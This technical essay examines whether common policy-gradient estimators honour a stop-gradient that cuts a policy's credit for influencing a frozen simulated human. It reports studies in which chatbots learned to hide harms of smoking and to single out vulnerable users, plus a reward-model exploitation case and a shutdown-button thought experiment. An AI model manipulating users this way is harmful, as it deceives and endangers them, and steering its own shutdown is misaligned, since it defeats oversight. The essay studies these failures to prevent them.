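# Which policy-gradient estimators respect a stop-gradient through a modelled human

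## The problem and the example used throughout

In reinforcement learning, a program called a *policy* chooses an action, a scoring rule gives the outcome a numerical score, and the training procedure adjusts the policy's parameters to make higher scores more likely. When the policy interacts with people, as a tutoring or customer-service agent does, the outcome depends on how a person responds. Training with real people is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly train a second model to predict what a person would say or do, and let the policy practise with that model.

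The designers of such a run may want the policy to get no credit for changing what the person thinks or does. The usual tool is a *stop-gradient*, an instruction to the training software to treat some quantity as a constant when it computes how to adjust the policy. Whether this removes the credit depends on which of several common methods the software uses to estimate the adjustment.

### Training against a modelled human

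The predictive model is a *modelled human* once its developers freeze it, so that further training leaves it unchanged. In each trial of a training step, the policy, which has parameters θ, chooses an action a. The modelled human takes a as input and returns a predicted response h, and a reward function computes a number r from a and h. From many trials, the training procedure estimates the gradient of the expected reward, meaning the direction in which a small change to θ would raise the average reward fastest, and moves θ slightly in that direction.

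*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes a current system of this kind, built at Meta. The researchers train a language model on human conversations to play the user, then freeze it. At each turn, the agent under training writes a reply based on the conversation so far, and this simulator writes the user's next message. The exchange continues until the task ends or the conversation reaches the turn limit. A task reward scores the whole conversation, and training updates only the agent's parameters.

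Much of the reward depends on who plays the user. Phan and colleagues ran a fixed agent, built on GPT-5.5, on τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools on a user's behalf. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of interactions with real users, and in 82.4% to 84.4% when off-the-shelf frontier models played the user.

Freezing the simulator does not stop the agent from being rewarded for its effect on the user. It prevents training from changing the simulator's parameters, but the agent's words still change the simulator's replies, and the replies still change the score. The training objective in *MIMESIS* is the average reward over conversations between the agent and the simulator, so it includes that effect in full.

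The action therefore affects the reward r along two paths. The *direct path* is its effect when the person's response h stays fixed. The *influence path* is its effect through the response, where the action changes h and h changes r.

### Why cut the influence path

An experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gives an idea of what can travel along the influence path. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one environment, the user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as trying a cigarette, and asks the chatbot for advice. The simulation gives users who go ahead a good experience, so they tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Over training,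 the chatbot learned to leave out the negative consequences, and many more users went ahead.

Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic, but it is a clear example of the influence path because the chatbot's words earn reward by changing what the person does. Another of their environments, built around therapy-like conversations, relaxes the assumption that everyone is exploitable. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them from cues in their background and encourage their harmful wishes, while behaving properly with everyone else.

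The result also doesn't seem to depend much on the training method. The main experiments used a repeated form of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a technique for learning from unpaired good and bad ratings, and preliminary runs with a different method gave similar results. Williams and colleagues attribute the result to imperfect feedback, and expect stronger optimisers to manipulate more effectively.

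A simulated person may also be easier to manipulate than a real one. *UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing user simulators neglect human strategic thinking, which leaves them open to manipulation by the agent. If so, a policy that trains against one of them will probably gain reward easily through the influence path.

The obvious remedies change the training data. Williams and colleagues tried mixing in safety examples and using other language models to filter out problematic conversations. Both helped in some environments and backfired in others, sometimes leaving subtler manipulation. Cutting the influence path instead changes the update itself. Training strengthens whatever the gradient credits, so an update that never credits an action for how it changed the person should not select for changing the person. There are reasons to doubt that this is enough to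 prevent manipulation.

The general idea has a history outside the engineering of user simulators. Demski (2019), in *Partial Agency*, an essay labelled "very rough intuitions", starts from game theory. If a player's opponents know the player's strategy, the strategy affects the player's payoff both through the moves it produces and through the opponents' reactions to knowing it. In a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs, the player maximises over the first effect and ignores the second. Demski writes the payoff as a function of two arguments, with the same strategy filling both, and describes this behaviour as sending the gradient through the first argument but not the second.

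Demski describes the same pattern in ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict known answers. A predictor might be able to answer one question slightly worse and thereby make a later question much easier. The gradient on the later question rewards the model for answering it well, but gives no special credit to whatever made it easy. Demski calls the quality of the single prediction a "legitimate" channel and the effect on later data an "illegitimate" one, and lists avoiding the manipulation of humans as another example of the pattern. Demski also concedes that optimising through only one argument of a function is mathematically strange.

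### Graphs with random nodes

A training run of this sort mixes computation with chance: some quantities follow from others by a formula, and some come out of a random draw. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, introduced a diagram for such mixtures. A *stochastic computation graph* has nodes joined by arrows, with no loops, and each node is one of three types:

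- An input node has a value that someone sets from outside. The parameters θ are an input node.
- A deterministic node is a fixed function of the nodes that point to it.
- A stochastic node is a random draw, whose probabilities depend on the nodes that point to it.

One node *influences* another if a chain of arrows leads from it to the other. It *deterministically influences* the other if every node in between is deterministic. The difference matters because backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in neural networks, uses the chain rule of calculus, which can pass a derivative through a formula but not through a bare random draw.

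The same training run can often be drawn as a graph in two ways. Suppose the policy samples its action a from a normal distribution centred on θ. In the first graph, a is a stochastic node with an arrow from θ, and there are arrows from a to the modelled human's response h, from a to the reward r, and from h to r. Here θ influences the reward, but not deterministically, because a is sampled. The second graph puts the randomness in a separate node ε, which does not depend on θ, and the action is a deterministic function of θ and ε. If the response is also a deterministic function of its inputs, θ deterministically influences the reward, and derivatives can pass from r back to θ both through h and along the direct arrow from a to r. Both graphs give the same action probabilities and expected reward, but they allow different methods of estimating the gradient.

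Weber, Heess and colleagues (2019), in *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs*, use a notation that separates the two paths neatly. They write ∂r/∂a for the direct derivative of r with respect to a, and dr/da for the total derivative, which takes every path from a to r into account. For the setting here,

dr/da = ∂r/∂a + (∂r/∂h)(dh/da).

The first term on the right belongs to the direct path and the second to the influence path. Multiplying the left-hand side by the effect of θ on a and averaging over the noise gives the *total gradient* of the expected reward. Applying the same steps to the first term alone gives the *cut gradient*.

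### The stop-gradient operator

The stop-gradient is meant to remove that second term. The documentation of JAX, a numerical computing library, describes its version as the identity function, which returns its argument unchanged, except that automatic differentiation treats the result as a constant. PyTorch, another widely used library, calls this operation *detach*. *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) writes it as ⊥, with the defining property ∇⊥(x) = 0.

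A stop-gradient returns its argument unchanged but is treated as having derivative 0. No ordinary function does both, because a function that returns its argument unchanged, f(x) = x, has derivative 1 everywhere. Ścibior and Wood (2021) point out in a footnote to *Differentiable Particle Filtering without Modifying the Forward Pass* that no function on the real numbers has the properties of a stop-gradient, and they warn that expressions containing one need extra care. Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) also decline to call such an expression a function in *Smooth Markets*.

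The stop-gradient operator, ⊥, acts on the computation, which has a forward pass that calculates values and a backward pass that calculates derivatives. It leaves values unchanged in the forward pass and blocks derivatives in the backward pass. For example, x·⊥(x) has the value x², but software that differentiates it returns x instead of 2x, the derivative of x². Foerster and colleagues therefore distinguish "evaluates to" from full equality, which also requires all the gradients to agree. They needed this distinction because they wanted a single expression that software could differentiate repeatedly and still get the right answer. Their main building block, exp(τ − ⊥(τ)), always evaluates to 1, but its gradient is the gradient of τ. In *Storchastic*, van Krieken and colleagues (2021) later made the forward pass an operator too, so that proofs could track whether evaluation or differentiation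 comes first.

Applying the stop-gradient to the modelled human takes one small change in the code, replacing the reward R(a, h) with R(a, ⊥(h)). Each action still gets the same reward, but backpropagation from the reward now yields only ∂r/∂a.

There is a trap in talking about this loosely. It is natural to say that the policy now maximises "the expected reward with a stop-gradient in it", but Ścibior and Wood treat integrals of expressions that contain a stop-gradient as undefined, and an expectation is an integral. A safer definition comes from Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*. They make two copies of the parameters, one for the places outside the stop-gradient and one for the places inside it, and differentiate with respect to the first copy alone. If H stands for the modelled human and a(θ, ε) for the action that parameters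 θ produce from noise ε, the two-copy function is

O(θ₁, θ₂) = E[ R( a(θ₁, ε), H(a(θ₂, ε)) ) ].

This is an ordinary function with an ordinary average over ε. Its derivative in θ₁, evaluated at θ₁ = θ₂ = θ, is the cut gradient. Its derivative in θ₂ at the same point is the part the cut removes, and the two derivatives add up to the total gradient. The function is also Demski's two-argument payoff, written in a form that can be calculated.

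When the two copies are set equal after differentiating, the resulting updates, which Shen and colleagues call semi-gradients, need not be the gradient of any objective. Gradient ascent increases an objective, whereas semi-gradient updates can cycle forever. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with two parameters, w₁·⊥(w₂) − (ϵ/2)(w₁² + w₂²), where ϵ is a small constant. Automatic differentiation returns (w₂ − ϵw₁, −ϵw₂). This is not the gradient of any function, because the first component changes with w₂ at rate 1 while the second changes with w₁ at rate 0, and in a true gradient those rates would be equal. The updates in this example do converge, but in general someone who adds a stop-gradient cannot assume that the policy is still moving towards a maximum of any objective.

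### The running example

A case small enough to solve by hand makes it possible to judge each method of estimating the gradient by its result. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its action is

a = θ + σε,

where ε is standard normal noise (mean 0, variance 1) and σ sets how much the policy varies its actions. The modelled human responds with

h = 2a,

and the reward is

r = −½(a − 1)² + h.

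One can read a as how hard an assistant pushes a recommendation. The task itself goes best at a = 1, and the first term of the reward penalises any departure from that. The response h is the person's enthusiasm, which rises by two units for every unit of pushing. The reward also increases with enthusiasm.

Averaging over the noise gives the expected reward, −½(θ − 1)² − ½σ² + 2θ. Its derivative is the total gradient:

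−(θ − 1) + 2.

This is zero at θ = 3, positive below 3 and negative above it, so it pushes θ toward 3 from either side. Training ends at θ = 3, apart from some jitter from the noise.

For the cut gradient, the two-copy function is O(θ₁, θ₂) = −½(θ₁ − 1)² − ½σ² + 2θ₂. The derivative in θ₁, with both copies then equal to θ, is

−(θ − 1),

and training ends at θ = 1. The missing 2 is the whole of the influence path: one unit of reward per unit of enthusiasm, times two units of enthusiasm per unit of pushing.

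| Average value of | at θ = 1 | at θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Response h | 2 | 6 |
| Task term −½(a − 1)² | −½σ² | −2 − ½σ² |
| Reward r | 2 − ½σ² | 4 − ½σ² |

The policy that ends at θ = 3 scores two units lower on the task but gets four more units of enthusiasm. Its reward is therefore higher, and a developer who watched only the reward curve would prefer it. At θ = 1 the person still responds to the action and the reward still includes that response, but training has not pushed the policy to make the response larger.

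The example is simpler than most real cases in that h enters the reward as a separate added term. The cut gradient is therefore the gradient of an ordinary objective, −½(θ − 1)², and following it won't lead to cycling, so any failure to reach θ = 1 must come from the estimator. The end point also shows how much of the influence path gets through. If a fraction λ does, the expected update is −(θ − 1) + 2λ and training ends at θ = 1 + 2λ, so a run that settles at 2 has let half of it through.

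### The estimators

Real training runs cannot work out the expected reward by hand, so they estimate its gradient from samples. Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* defines credit assignment as the problem of turning feedback into strategy improvements, and three families of estimator go about it in different ways:

- The *pathwise* estimator, also called reparameterized, puts the randomness in an outside noise source and backpropagates from the reward to θ, passing through the modelled human on the way.
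- The *score-function* estimator, also called REINFORCE or the likelihood-ratio estimator, samples an action and multiplies the reward it earned by the gradient of the log-probability of that action, so that well-rewarded actions become more likely.
- A *critic*-based estimator first trains a separate function, the critic, to predict the reward or the longer-run return, and then improves the policy using the critic's predictions or their derivatives.

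Schulman and colleagues show that, under some smoothness conditions, the pathwise and score-function estimators are both unbiased, meaning that each gives the true gradient of the expected reward on average. A critic that predicts accurately enough gives the same result. With no stop-gradient, all three should therefore reach θ = 3 in the running example, and the choice between them depends mostly on convenience and noise.

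The three estimators agree on the total gradient. But a stop-gradient changes only the derivatives that backpropagation would pass along, and not all three estimators get their information about the human through backpropagation. An estimator *honours the cut* if its expected update equals the cut gradient once the stop-gradient is in place. The question is which estimators end at θ = 1 when the reward is R(a, ⊥(h)), and which still end at θ = 3.

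## Deciding which influences to cut

In the running example, only one route leads from the action through the person to the reward, so a single stop-gradient cuts it. A conversation with several turns has more routes, and the designers may want to keep the influence that some of them carry. They have to decide which routes to cut before they can ask whether an estimator respects the cut.

### Every route from the first action to the reward

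Suppose the policy is an assistant that helps someone draw up a household budget in a shared spreadsheet. Its first action, a₁, is an edit to the spreadsheet together with a message explaining the edit. The edited spreadsheet is the world state, s. The modelled human reads the message, looks at the spreadsheet and gives a response, h, which covers both how pleased the person is and what they want next. The assistant sees s and h and makes a second edit, a₂. The reward r depends on the quality of the spreadsheet and on how pleased the person is. The graph has these arrows:

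- a₁ → s (the edit) and a₁ → h (the message)
- s → h (the person looks at the spreadsheet), s → a₂ and s → r
- h → a₂ and h → r
- a₂ → r

Six routes lead from the first action to the reward.

| Route | What earns the credit |
|---|---|
| a₁ → s → r | The first edit improves the spreadsheet |
| a₁ → s → a₂ → r | The first edit makes a better second edit possible |
| a₁ → h → r | The message pleases the person |
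| a₁ → h → a₂ → r | The message changes what the person asks for next |
| a₁ → s → h → r | The look of the spreadsheet pleases the person |
| a₁ → s → h → a₂ → r | The look of the spreadsheet changes what the person asks for next |

The influence path consists of the four routes that pass through h. A developer who thinks influence happens in the chat might detach only the message, which blocks the arrow a₁ → h but leaves open both routes in which the person sees the edited spreadsheet.

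A small change to the running example shows how large such a leak can be. Let the action set the world state, so that s = a. Let the person respond equally to the message and to what they see, so that h = a + s, and let the reward be −½(s − 1)² + h. The response is still 2a, and training without a stop-gradient still ends at θ = 3. Detaching the message replaces h with ⊥(a) + s, and backpropagation then gives an average gradient of −(θ − 1) + 1. Half of the gradient through the person's response remains, and training ends at θ = 2. If the developer also detaches the person's view of s, training ends at θ = 1.

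Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, treat the general case of any number of steps. They split the state at each step into a protected part, which the policy should not use as a means to an end, and everything else. A person's preferences are one example of a protected part. They prove that deleting the arrows into the protected part from the action and from the rest of the state, at every step from the current action onwards, is enough to remove the incentive to control it. They also warn that leaving the protected part out of the reward function does not solve the problem, because the two parts of the state affect each other.

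### Checking a cut against the graph

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a way to check a proposed cut using only the arrows of a causal influence diagram. In these diagrams, arrows stand for cause and effect, some nodes are decisions, and some are utilities, the quantities that the agent maximises. The paper's central definition is the *instrumental control incentive*. There is such an incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, keeping everything else about the original decision the same but giving X the value it would have had under some other decision would change the expected utility.

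In the running example, the best average action is 3 and the average response is 6. If the action stays the same but the person responds as they would to an action of 4, the reward rises by 2. The policy therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the person's enthusiasm.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits such an incentive on X if and only if a directed path leads from the decision to a utility node through X. "Admits" means that the incentive exists for at least one set of functions and probabilities that fits the arrows. A missing path therefore rules the incentive out, but the incentive may be absent even when there is a path.

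The budget task has two decisions, but the theorem applies if we fix a policy for the second edit in advance, which makes a₂ an ordinary node. The spreadsheet, the response and the second edit all lie on paths from a₁ to r. The designers want this for the spreadsheet and the second edit, since the assistant's job is to produce a good budget. Deleting only the message arrow leaves the path a₁ → s → h → r, so the graph still admits an incentive on the response. Deleting s → h as well leaves no path from a₁ through h.

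The test does not measure how strong an incentive is, and it requires knowing the causal relationships. These should be easier to establish for a simulated person than for a real one, because developers can trace in the code what the model receives. The theorem also describes a policy that is optimal for the edited graph, so the result applies to a training run only if the estimator excludes the influence that was cut.

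### Input, output or part of the person

To cut at the person's input, a developer gives the modelled human detached copies of everything it reads, because detaching the spreadsheet everywhere would also remove the credit for improving it. The developer can then choose which individual influences to cut. For example, they could detach the message but leave the person's view of the spreadsheet attached, so that the assistant earns credit when the person likes a better budget. But the assistant would then also earn credit for a budget that only looks better, for example because it hides an overdraft on a second sheet. Input cuts are also easy to break later, since any new input, such as a screenshot, needs its own stop-gradient.

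A single stop-gradient on h cuts the human model at its output, so it covers every input, including any missing from the graph. But h feeds into both the reward and the assistant's next action, a₂. Detaching only the copy that enters the reward leaves the path a₁ → h → a₂ → r open, so the assistant can still get credit for talking the person into a request that is easy to do well. Detaching h before it reaches either one closes that path, but also removes the credit for clarifying questions. For example, asking whether the rent includes heating is useful only because the answer improves the next edit. Both kinds of credit travel along the same arrows, so no placement of the stop-gradient on this graph can remove one and keep the other.

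A more ambitious option is to cut only part of the person's state. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) shows how this can fail. In its example, an algorithm chooses a new player's first opponent in a mobile game and earns more when the player buys expensive items. To remove the credit for changing how the player ranks the items, the designers have the algorithm predict purchases as if the rankings had stayed the same, but let the player's knowledge of the game change.

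Suppose a sword and a more expensive mace are equally good. Losing to an opponent with a mace makes the player overrate maces, but it also teaches the player how to use one. Knowledge of maces and a high ranking for maces always appear together in the data, so a model that predicts purchases from rankings and one that predicts them from knowledge both fit perfectly, and the data can't be used to tell which is right. With the second model, holding the rankings fixed changes nothing, and the algorithm keeps choosing opponents with maces. Cutting the influence of rankings does work in a variant where the cheap and the expensive item are both swords, because the player then learns the same thing from either opponent.

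In the comments on the post, an *Agent Incentives* co-author agreed that removing a control incentive does not protect a variable from side effects. Armstrong replied that the danger is greater, because the agent can learn to act as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. This is a reason to cut a modelled human's whole response, rather than only part of it, unless the training data separate the parts well.

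### Delicate state and stability

Designers still need a way to decide what to protect. Farquhar and colleagues call part of a state *delicate* if it is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm. They give political beliefs as one example.

A state can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no defensible ranking of its values, or the designers may not trust themselves to write one down. The law may forbid steering it, as with the market price of an asset. A reward may also be unenforceable. If the state is the code that computes the reward, an altered version might no longer penalise the alteration. In the budget task, the spreadsheet's arithmetic is easy to reward and needs no protection, but the person's attitude to debt is probably delicate. Satisfaction with the finished budget could be classed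 as delicate or not. In a simulated recommender system, Farquhar and colleagues treat users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty to the platform, because they consider it acceptable to earn loyalty through good service. They describe such choices as complicated ethical decisions.

Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026) divides preferences more finely, into four layers: short-term wants, instrumental goals (preferences about means), identity, and abstract values. A designer might accept that the assistant changes which savings account a person favours, which is a preference about means, but not want it to receive credit for changing how much the person feels they owe their parents. Kanwal and Tran also argue that interaction shapes all four layers. If the layers shift together in the training data, a cut on one layer faces the same difficulty as the cut on item rankings.

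Farquhar and colleagues add a further condition, *stability*. A state is stable if actions that are not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a website that makes users type a command in full before deleting their work, which prevents accidents but does not stop an attacker. A secret password would help with both. Removing an incentive is most useful for states that are robust to accidents but vulnerable to deliberate action. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while being pulled in many directions. One counterexample can show that a state is unstable, but proving stability is hard. An unstable state can drift even under a policy that has no incentive to move it.

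### What the cut costs

The most immediate drawback of cutting the route through the person appears when their rating is the whole reward. If we delete the task term from the running example, r = h = 2a. The total gradient is then 2, but the cut gradient is zero for every θ, so the policy learns nothing. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated user ratings are close to this case. Cutting the route through the user would have removed both the reward for manipulation and the reward for good answers.

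Such a run needs a separate evaluator that scores the action without using the person's reaction to it. For a recommender system, Everitt and colleagues propose replacing real clicks with clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The model must predict what the user would have clicked before seeing any recommendations, and one way to achieve this is to train it on posts shown individually. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post objects that learning from one post per user would leave far less training data and could make the recommendations much worse.

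An evaluator built from someone's original preferences also holds that person to those preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Charlie, who endorses unhealthy thought patterns at the time a therapy chatbot's reward model learns his preferences. The chatbot may then encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. The paper calls this kind of effect reward lock-in.

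Ignoring an influence is not always safer, as when developers retrain the evaluator while the policy improves. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study reward models retrained on feedback about the policy's own outputs. The full gradient then includes a term for the policy's effect on the reward model's future parameters. Standard methods drop this term. They show that without it the policy can exploit the reward model's blind spots, and the resulting feedback reinforces the errors. They restore the term as a regulariser on the policy's steering of the reward model. A stop-gradient on the human's response therefore does not settle how to handle the policy's influence on the evaluator.

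The cut also removes credit for useful influence. If the assistant warns that a loan has a ruinous interest rate, most of the benefit comes from the person not taking the loan, which lies on the influence path. As Carroll and colleagues point out, beneficial influence may be the main reason to build a tutor or a therapy chatbot. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes removing an incentive to change someone's preferences from adding an incentive to preserve them. It often favours removal because that doesn't block changes that come from good arguments or evidence. The assistant may therefore still give the warning, but training no longer rewards its effect, and even a small penalty for long messages could teach the assistant to leave the warning out.

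In the budget graph, a stop-gradient can't cut manipulation and keep rational persuasion, because both run from the message to the response. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes the two by process: rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that a person can scrutinise, while manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason. A designer can instead score the warning itself for accuracy and clarity, regardless of what the person does next. That score survives the cut because it belongs to the direct path.

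Scoring messages for manipulative language is weaker than measuring their effect. In experiments with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for people whose preferences change, and found that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious objectives requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every preference the person might come to have. In some of their examples, doing nothing is the only policy that qualifies.

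Cutting an influence may also leave no single best action. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, imagines an AI system that ignores its effect on whether someone presses its shutdown button. If nobody presses the button, the system scores best by making ten paperclips, but doing so causes someone to press it. If the system takes the press as given, it scores best by shutting down immediately, but then nobody presses the button. The only stable policy chooses each action half the time. Semi-gradient updates could therefore cycle, since each one changes the response that the next treats as fixed.

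### What to write down first

A designer should settle the following before picking an estimator:

1. The graph, including everything the modelled human reads and everywhere its response goes, in later turns as well as in the reward.
2. Which parts of the person are delicate, and why. For the budget assistant, this might be attitudes to debt but not knowledge of tax rules.
3. Which arrows to cut. Detaching the response only where it enters the reward keeps the credit for clarifying questions, and the designer should record that it also leaves room to steer the person towards easy requests.
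4. What scores the work in place of the person's reaction, what data it learned from, and whether anyone will retrain it during the run.
5. Which useful influence loses its credit, and what direct reward replaces it, such as points for an accurate warning about a loan.
6. What evidence there is that the delicate parts are stable under a policy that isn't trying to change them.

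## Backpropagating through the human model

In the pathwise estimator, all information about the person enters as a derivative through the modelled human. A stop-gradient sets that derivative to zero, so it works in this case, which is the one it was designed for.

### The term that detaching deletes

Once the software has drawn the noise ε, a single trial is an ordinary function of θ. Multiplying the direct term and the influence term by ∂a/∂θ gives its derivative:

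dr/dθ = (∂R/∂a)(∂a/∂θ) + (∂R/∂h)(dH/da)(∂a/∂θ).

In the running example, ∂a/∂θ = 1, ∂R/∂a = −(a − 1), ∂R/∂h = 1 and dH/da = 2, so the derivative is −(a − 1) + 2. Its average over the noise is the total gradient.

The factor dH/da, the sensitivity of the modelled human to the action, appears only in the influence term. Detaching the human model's input makes the software treat this factor as zero:

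```
eps   = normal(0, 1)
a     = theta + sigma * eps
h     = human(detach(a))          # without the cut: human(a)
r     = -0.5 * (a - 1)**2 + h
theta = theta + lr * grad(r, theta)
```

Suppose θ = 2, σ = 1 and the sampled noise is 0.5. Then a = 2.5, h = 5 and r = 3.875, with or without the detach. Without the detach, the derivative is −1.5 + 2 = 0.5, so the update raises θ. The detach removes the 2, which leaves a derivative of −1.5, so the update lowers θ.

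With the detach, the average update is −(θ − 1), which is the cut gradient, so the pathwise estimator respects the cut and training ends at θ = 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, a policy that starts at θ = 3 is at about 1.24 on average after 20 updates.

Detaching also saves computation. The modelled human is frozen and no derivative has to pass through it, so the developer can run it with gradient recording off. The saving matters when the modelled human is a large language model.

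### What has to be differentiable

According to *Gradient Informed Proximal Policy Optimization* (Son, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), the pathwise estimator normally requires continuous states and actions, a differentiable reward and a differentiable simulator. The policy must also produce its action by transforming outside noise ε, typically as a mean plus a scale times ε.

With the cut, the modelled human no longer needs to be differentiable, because no gradient passes back through it. The reward must still be differentiable in the action, and so must any part of the world that should carry credit, such as the spreadsheet in the budget task.

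Backpropagation raises no error when the reward fails this condition. In *ABPT*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained simulated quadrotor drones. Their racing task rewards a drone for getting closer to a gate and adds a fixed bonus for flying through it. The bonus is a constant that switches on, so it contributes no derivative, and backpropagation optimises only the distance. Plain backpropagation did worst of the four algorithms compared on that task. On hovering and tracking, where the whole reward is differentiable, it beat one of the other three, PPO (proximal policy optimization), a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm that never differentiates the reward.

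A budget assistant has the same problem if its task reward comes from a pass/fail check, such as whether the columns balance. If the rest of the reward is the user's satisfaction, cutting the influence path leaves no gradient.

A jump in the human model can hide a missing stop-gradient. Suppose the person's enthusiasm is 0 for any a below 2 and 4 above it. The action still influences the person, but the derivative of h is zero wherever it exists. The pathwise estimator therefore returns −(a − 1) even without a stop-gradient, and training ends at the intended θ = 1. If a developer later replaces the jump with a smooth curve to make the simulator more realistic, the influence term comes back. A run that ends at θ = 1 is therefore poor evidence that the code contains a stop-gradient.

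### When the action is text

Most modelled humans of current interest read text, which doesn't meet the requirement of continuous actions. A language model's action is a token (a word or piece of a word) drawn at random from a vocabulary. A tiny change in θ changes the probabilities but nearly always leaves the drawn token the same, so the token has no useful derivative with respect to θ.

An exact gradient would require evaluating the reward for every token in the vocabulary, which takes too much compute. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) describes the usual substitutes. One is the *straight-through* estimator, which samples a token as usual in the forward pass. In the backward pass, it treats the derivative of the token probabilities as the derivative of the token itself.

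The *Gumbel-softmax* method adds independent noise from a Gumbel distribution to each token's score. Picking the token with the highest total would then draw each token with exactly the right probability. The noise doesn't depend on the scores, as the pathwise estimator requires, but the pick is discontinuous, so the method replaces it with a softmax, which spreads weight over all the tokens. The temperature, τ, controls the spread, and at low τ almost all the weight falls on the token with the highest total. The straight-through version uses the sampled token in the forward pass and the softmax's derivative in the backward pass.

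In code, a straight-through token contains a stop-gradient of its own. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) writes the vector that goes into a reward model as

e_soft + ⊥(e_hard − e_soft),

where e_hard is the vector for the drawn token and e_soft is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by probability. The expression has the value e_hard and the derivative of e_soft. This stop-gradient exists to let credit through. To cut the influence path, the developer has to detach the whole expression again before it goes into the human model. An auditor who searches the code for "detach" and finds only the one inside the token has not found a cut.

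These substitutes are biased, and a two-action version of the running example shows where the bias goes. Let the assistant either recommend something (a = 1), with probability p, or say nothing (a = 0), with the same response and reward formulas as before. If θ is the log-odds of recommending, every gradient has a common factor p(1 − p). What multiplies it is:

| Term | Exact | Straight-through |
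|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.5 | 1 − p |
| Influence | 2 | 2 |

The straight-through estimator computes the influence term exactly because h is linear in a, but it gets the direct term wrong because the task reward is nonlinear. Detaching the human model's input removes the influence row from both columns. The stop-gradient blocks that path completely because any approximation the software makes for the token is multiplied by zero there.

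But the bias matters more once the cut is in place. At p = 0.9, the straight-through total without the cut is 2.1 instead of 2.5, an error of 16%. With the cut, it is 0.1 instead of 0.5, an error of 80%. A developer who found a relaxation accurate enough without the cut should test it again with the cut.

Reducing the bias usually adds noise. ReinMax, a more accurate relative of straight-through that averages derivatives at pairs of tokens, would be exact in this example. When Wang and Bui measured it on a small generative model, its gradients had a standard deviation of 7.4, against 2.7 for straight-through. They describe a similar trade-off for Gumbel-softmax, where lowering the temperature reduces bias but increases variance. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a paper on image generation, argues that some bias in the straight-through version remains even as the temperature goes to zero, because the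 forward and backward passes use different vectors. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025), which covers simulations of many interacting individuals, likewise treats some bias as necessary for getting any gradient through discrete choices.

A method described as using "reparameterization" may not use a pathwise gradient. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) trains language models that reason in weighted mixtures of tokens, and it uses the Gumbel trick to produce those mixtures. It is still a score-function method because it treats the noise itself as the action and works with that noise's probability density, in the style of GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models.

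### Where the cut update comes to rest

The cut update need not ascend any objective, which raises the question of what it converges to. Research on *performative prediction*, where a model's predictions change the data it predicts, answers much of this question. In the standard example, a bank that forecasts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

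*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) splits the gradient of the loss into a term with the data distribution held fixed and a term for the distribution's reaction to the model. With rewards in place of losses, these are the direct and influence terms. The split uses the same construction as the two-copy function O(θ₁, θ₂).

Dropping the reaction term gives *repeated gradient descent*, which collects data under the current model, takes one step as though the data would stay the same, and repeats. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses this procedure. It calls a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data it brings about, and *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that model brings about. If repeated gradient descent converges, it converges to a stable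 point. In the running example, θ = 1 is stable because a = 1 is the best action for any fixed level of enthusiasm, but θ = 3 is optimal.

Their coin example is useful because all the answers differ. A model predicts a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The natural bias is μ, and each unit of predicted bias, θ, adds ε to the real one. The stable prediction is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = ε = 0.2:

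| Prediction | Predicted bias | Actual bias |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The optimal prediction exaggerates the coin's bias because this makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, and the gain outweighs the loss in accuracy. The stable prediction is accurate, but it differs from 0.2, the right answer for a coin that no prediction influences. The stop-gradient removes the credit for influencing the coin, but the prediction still influences it, and the stable point reflects that influence.

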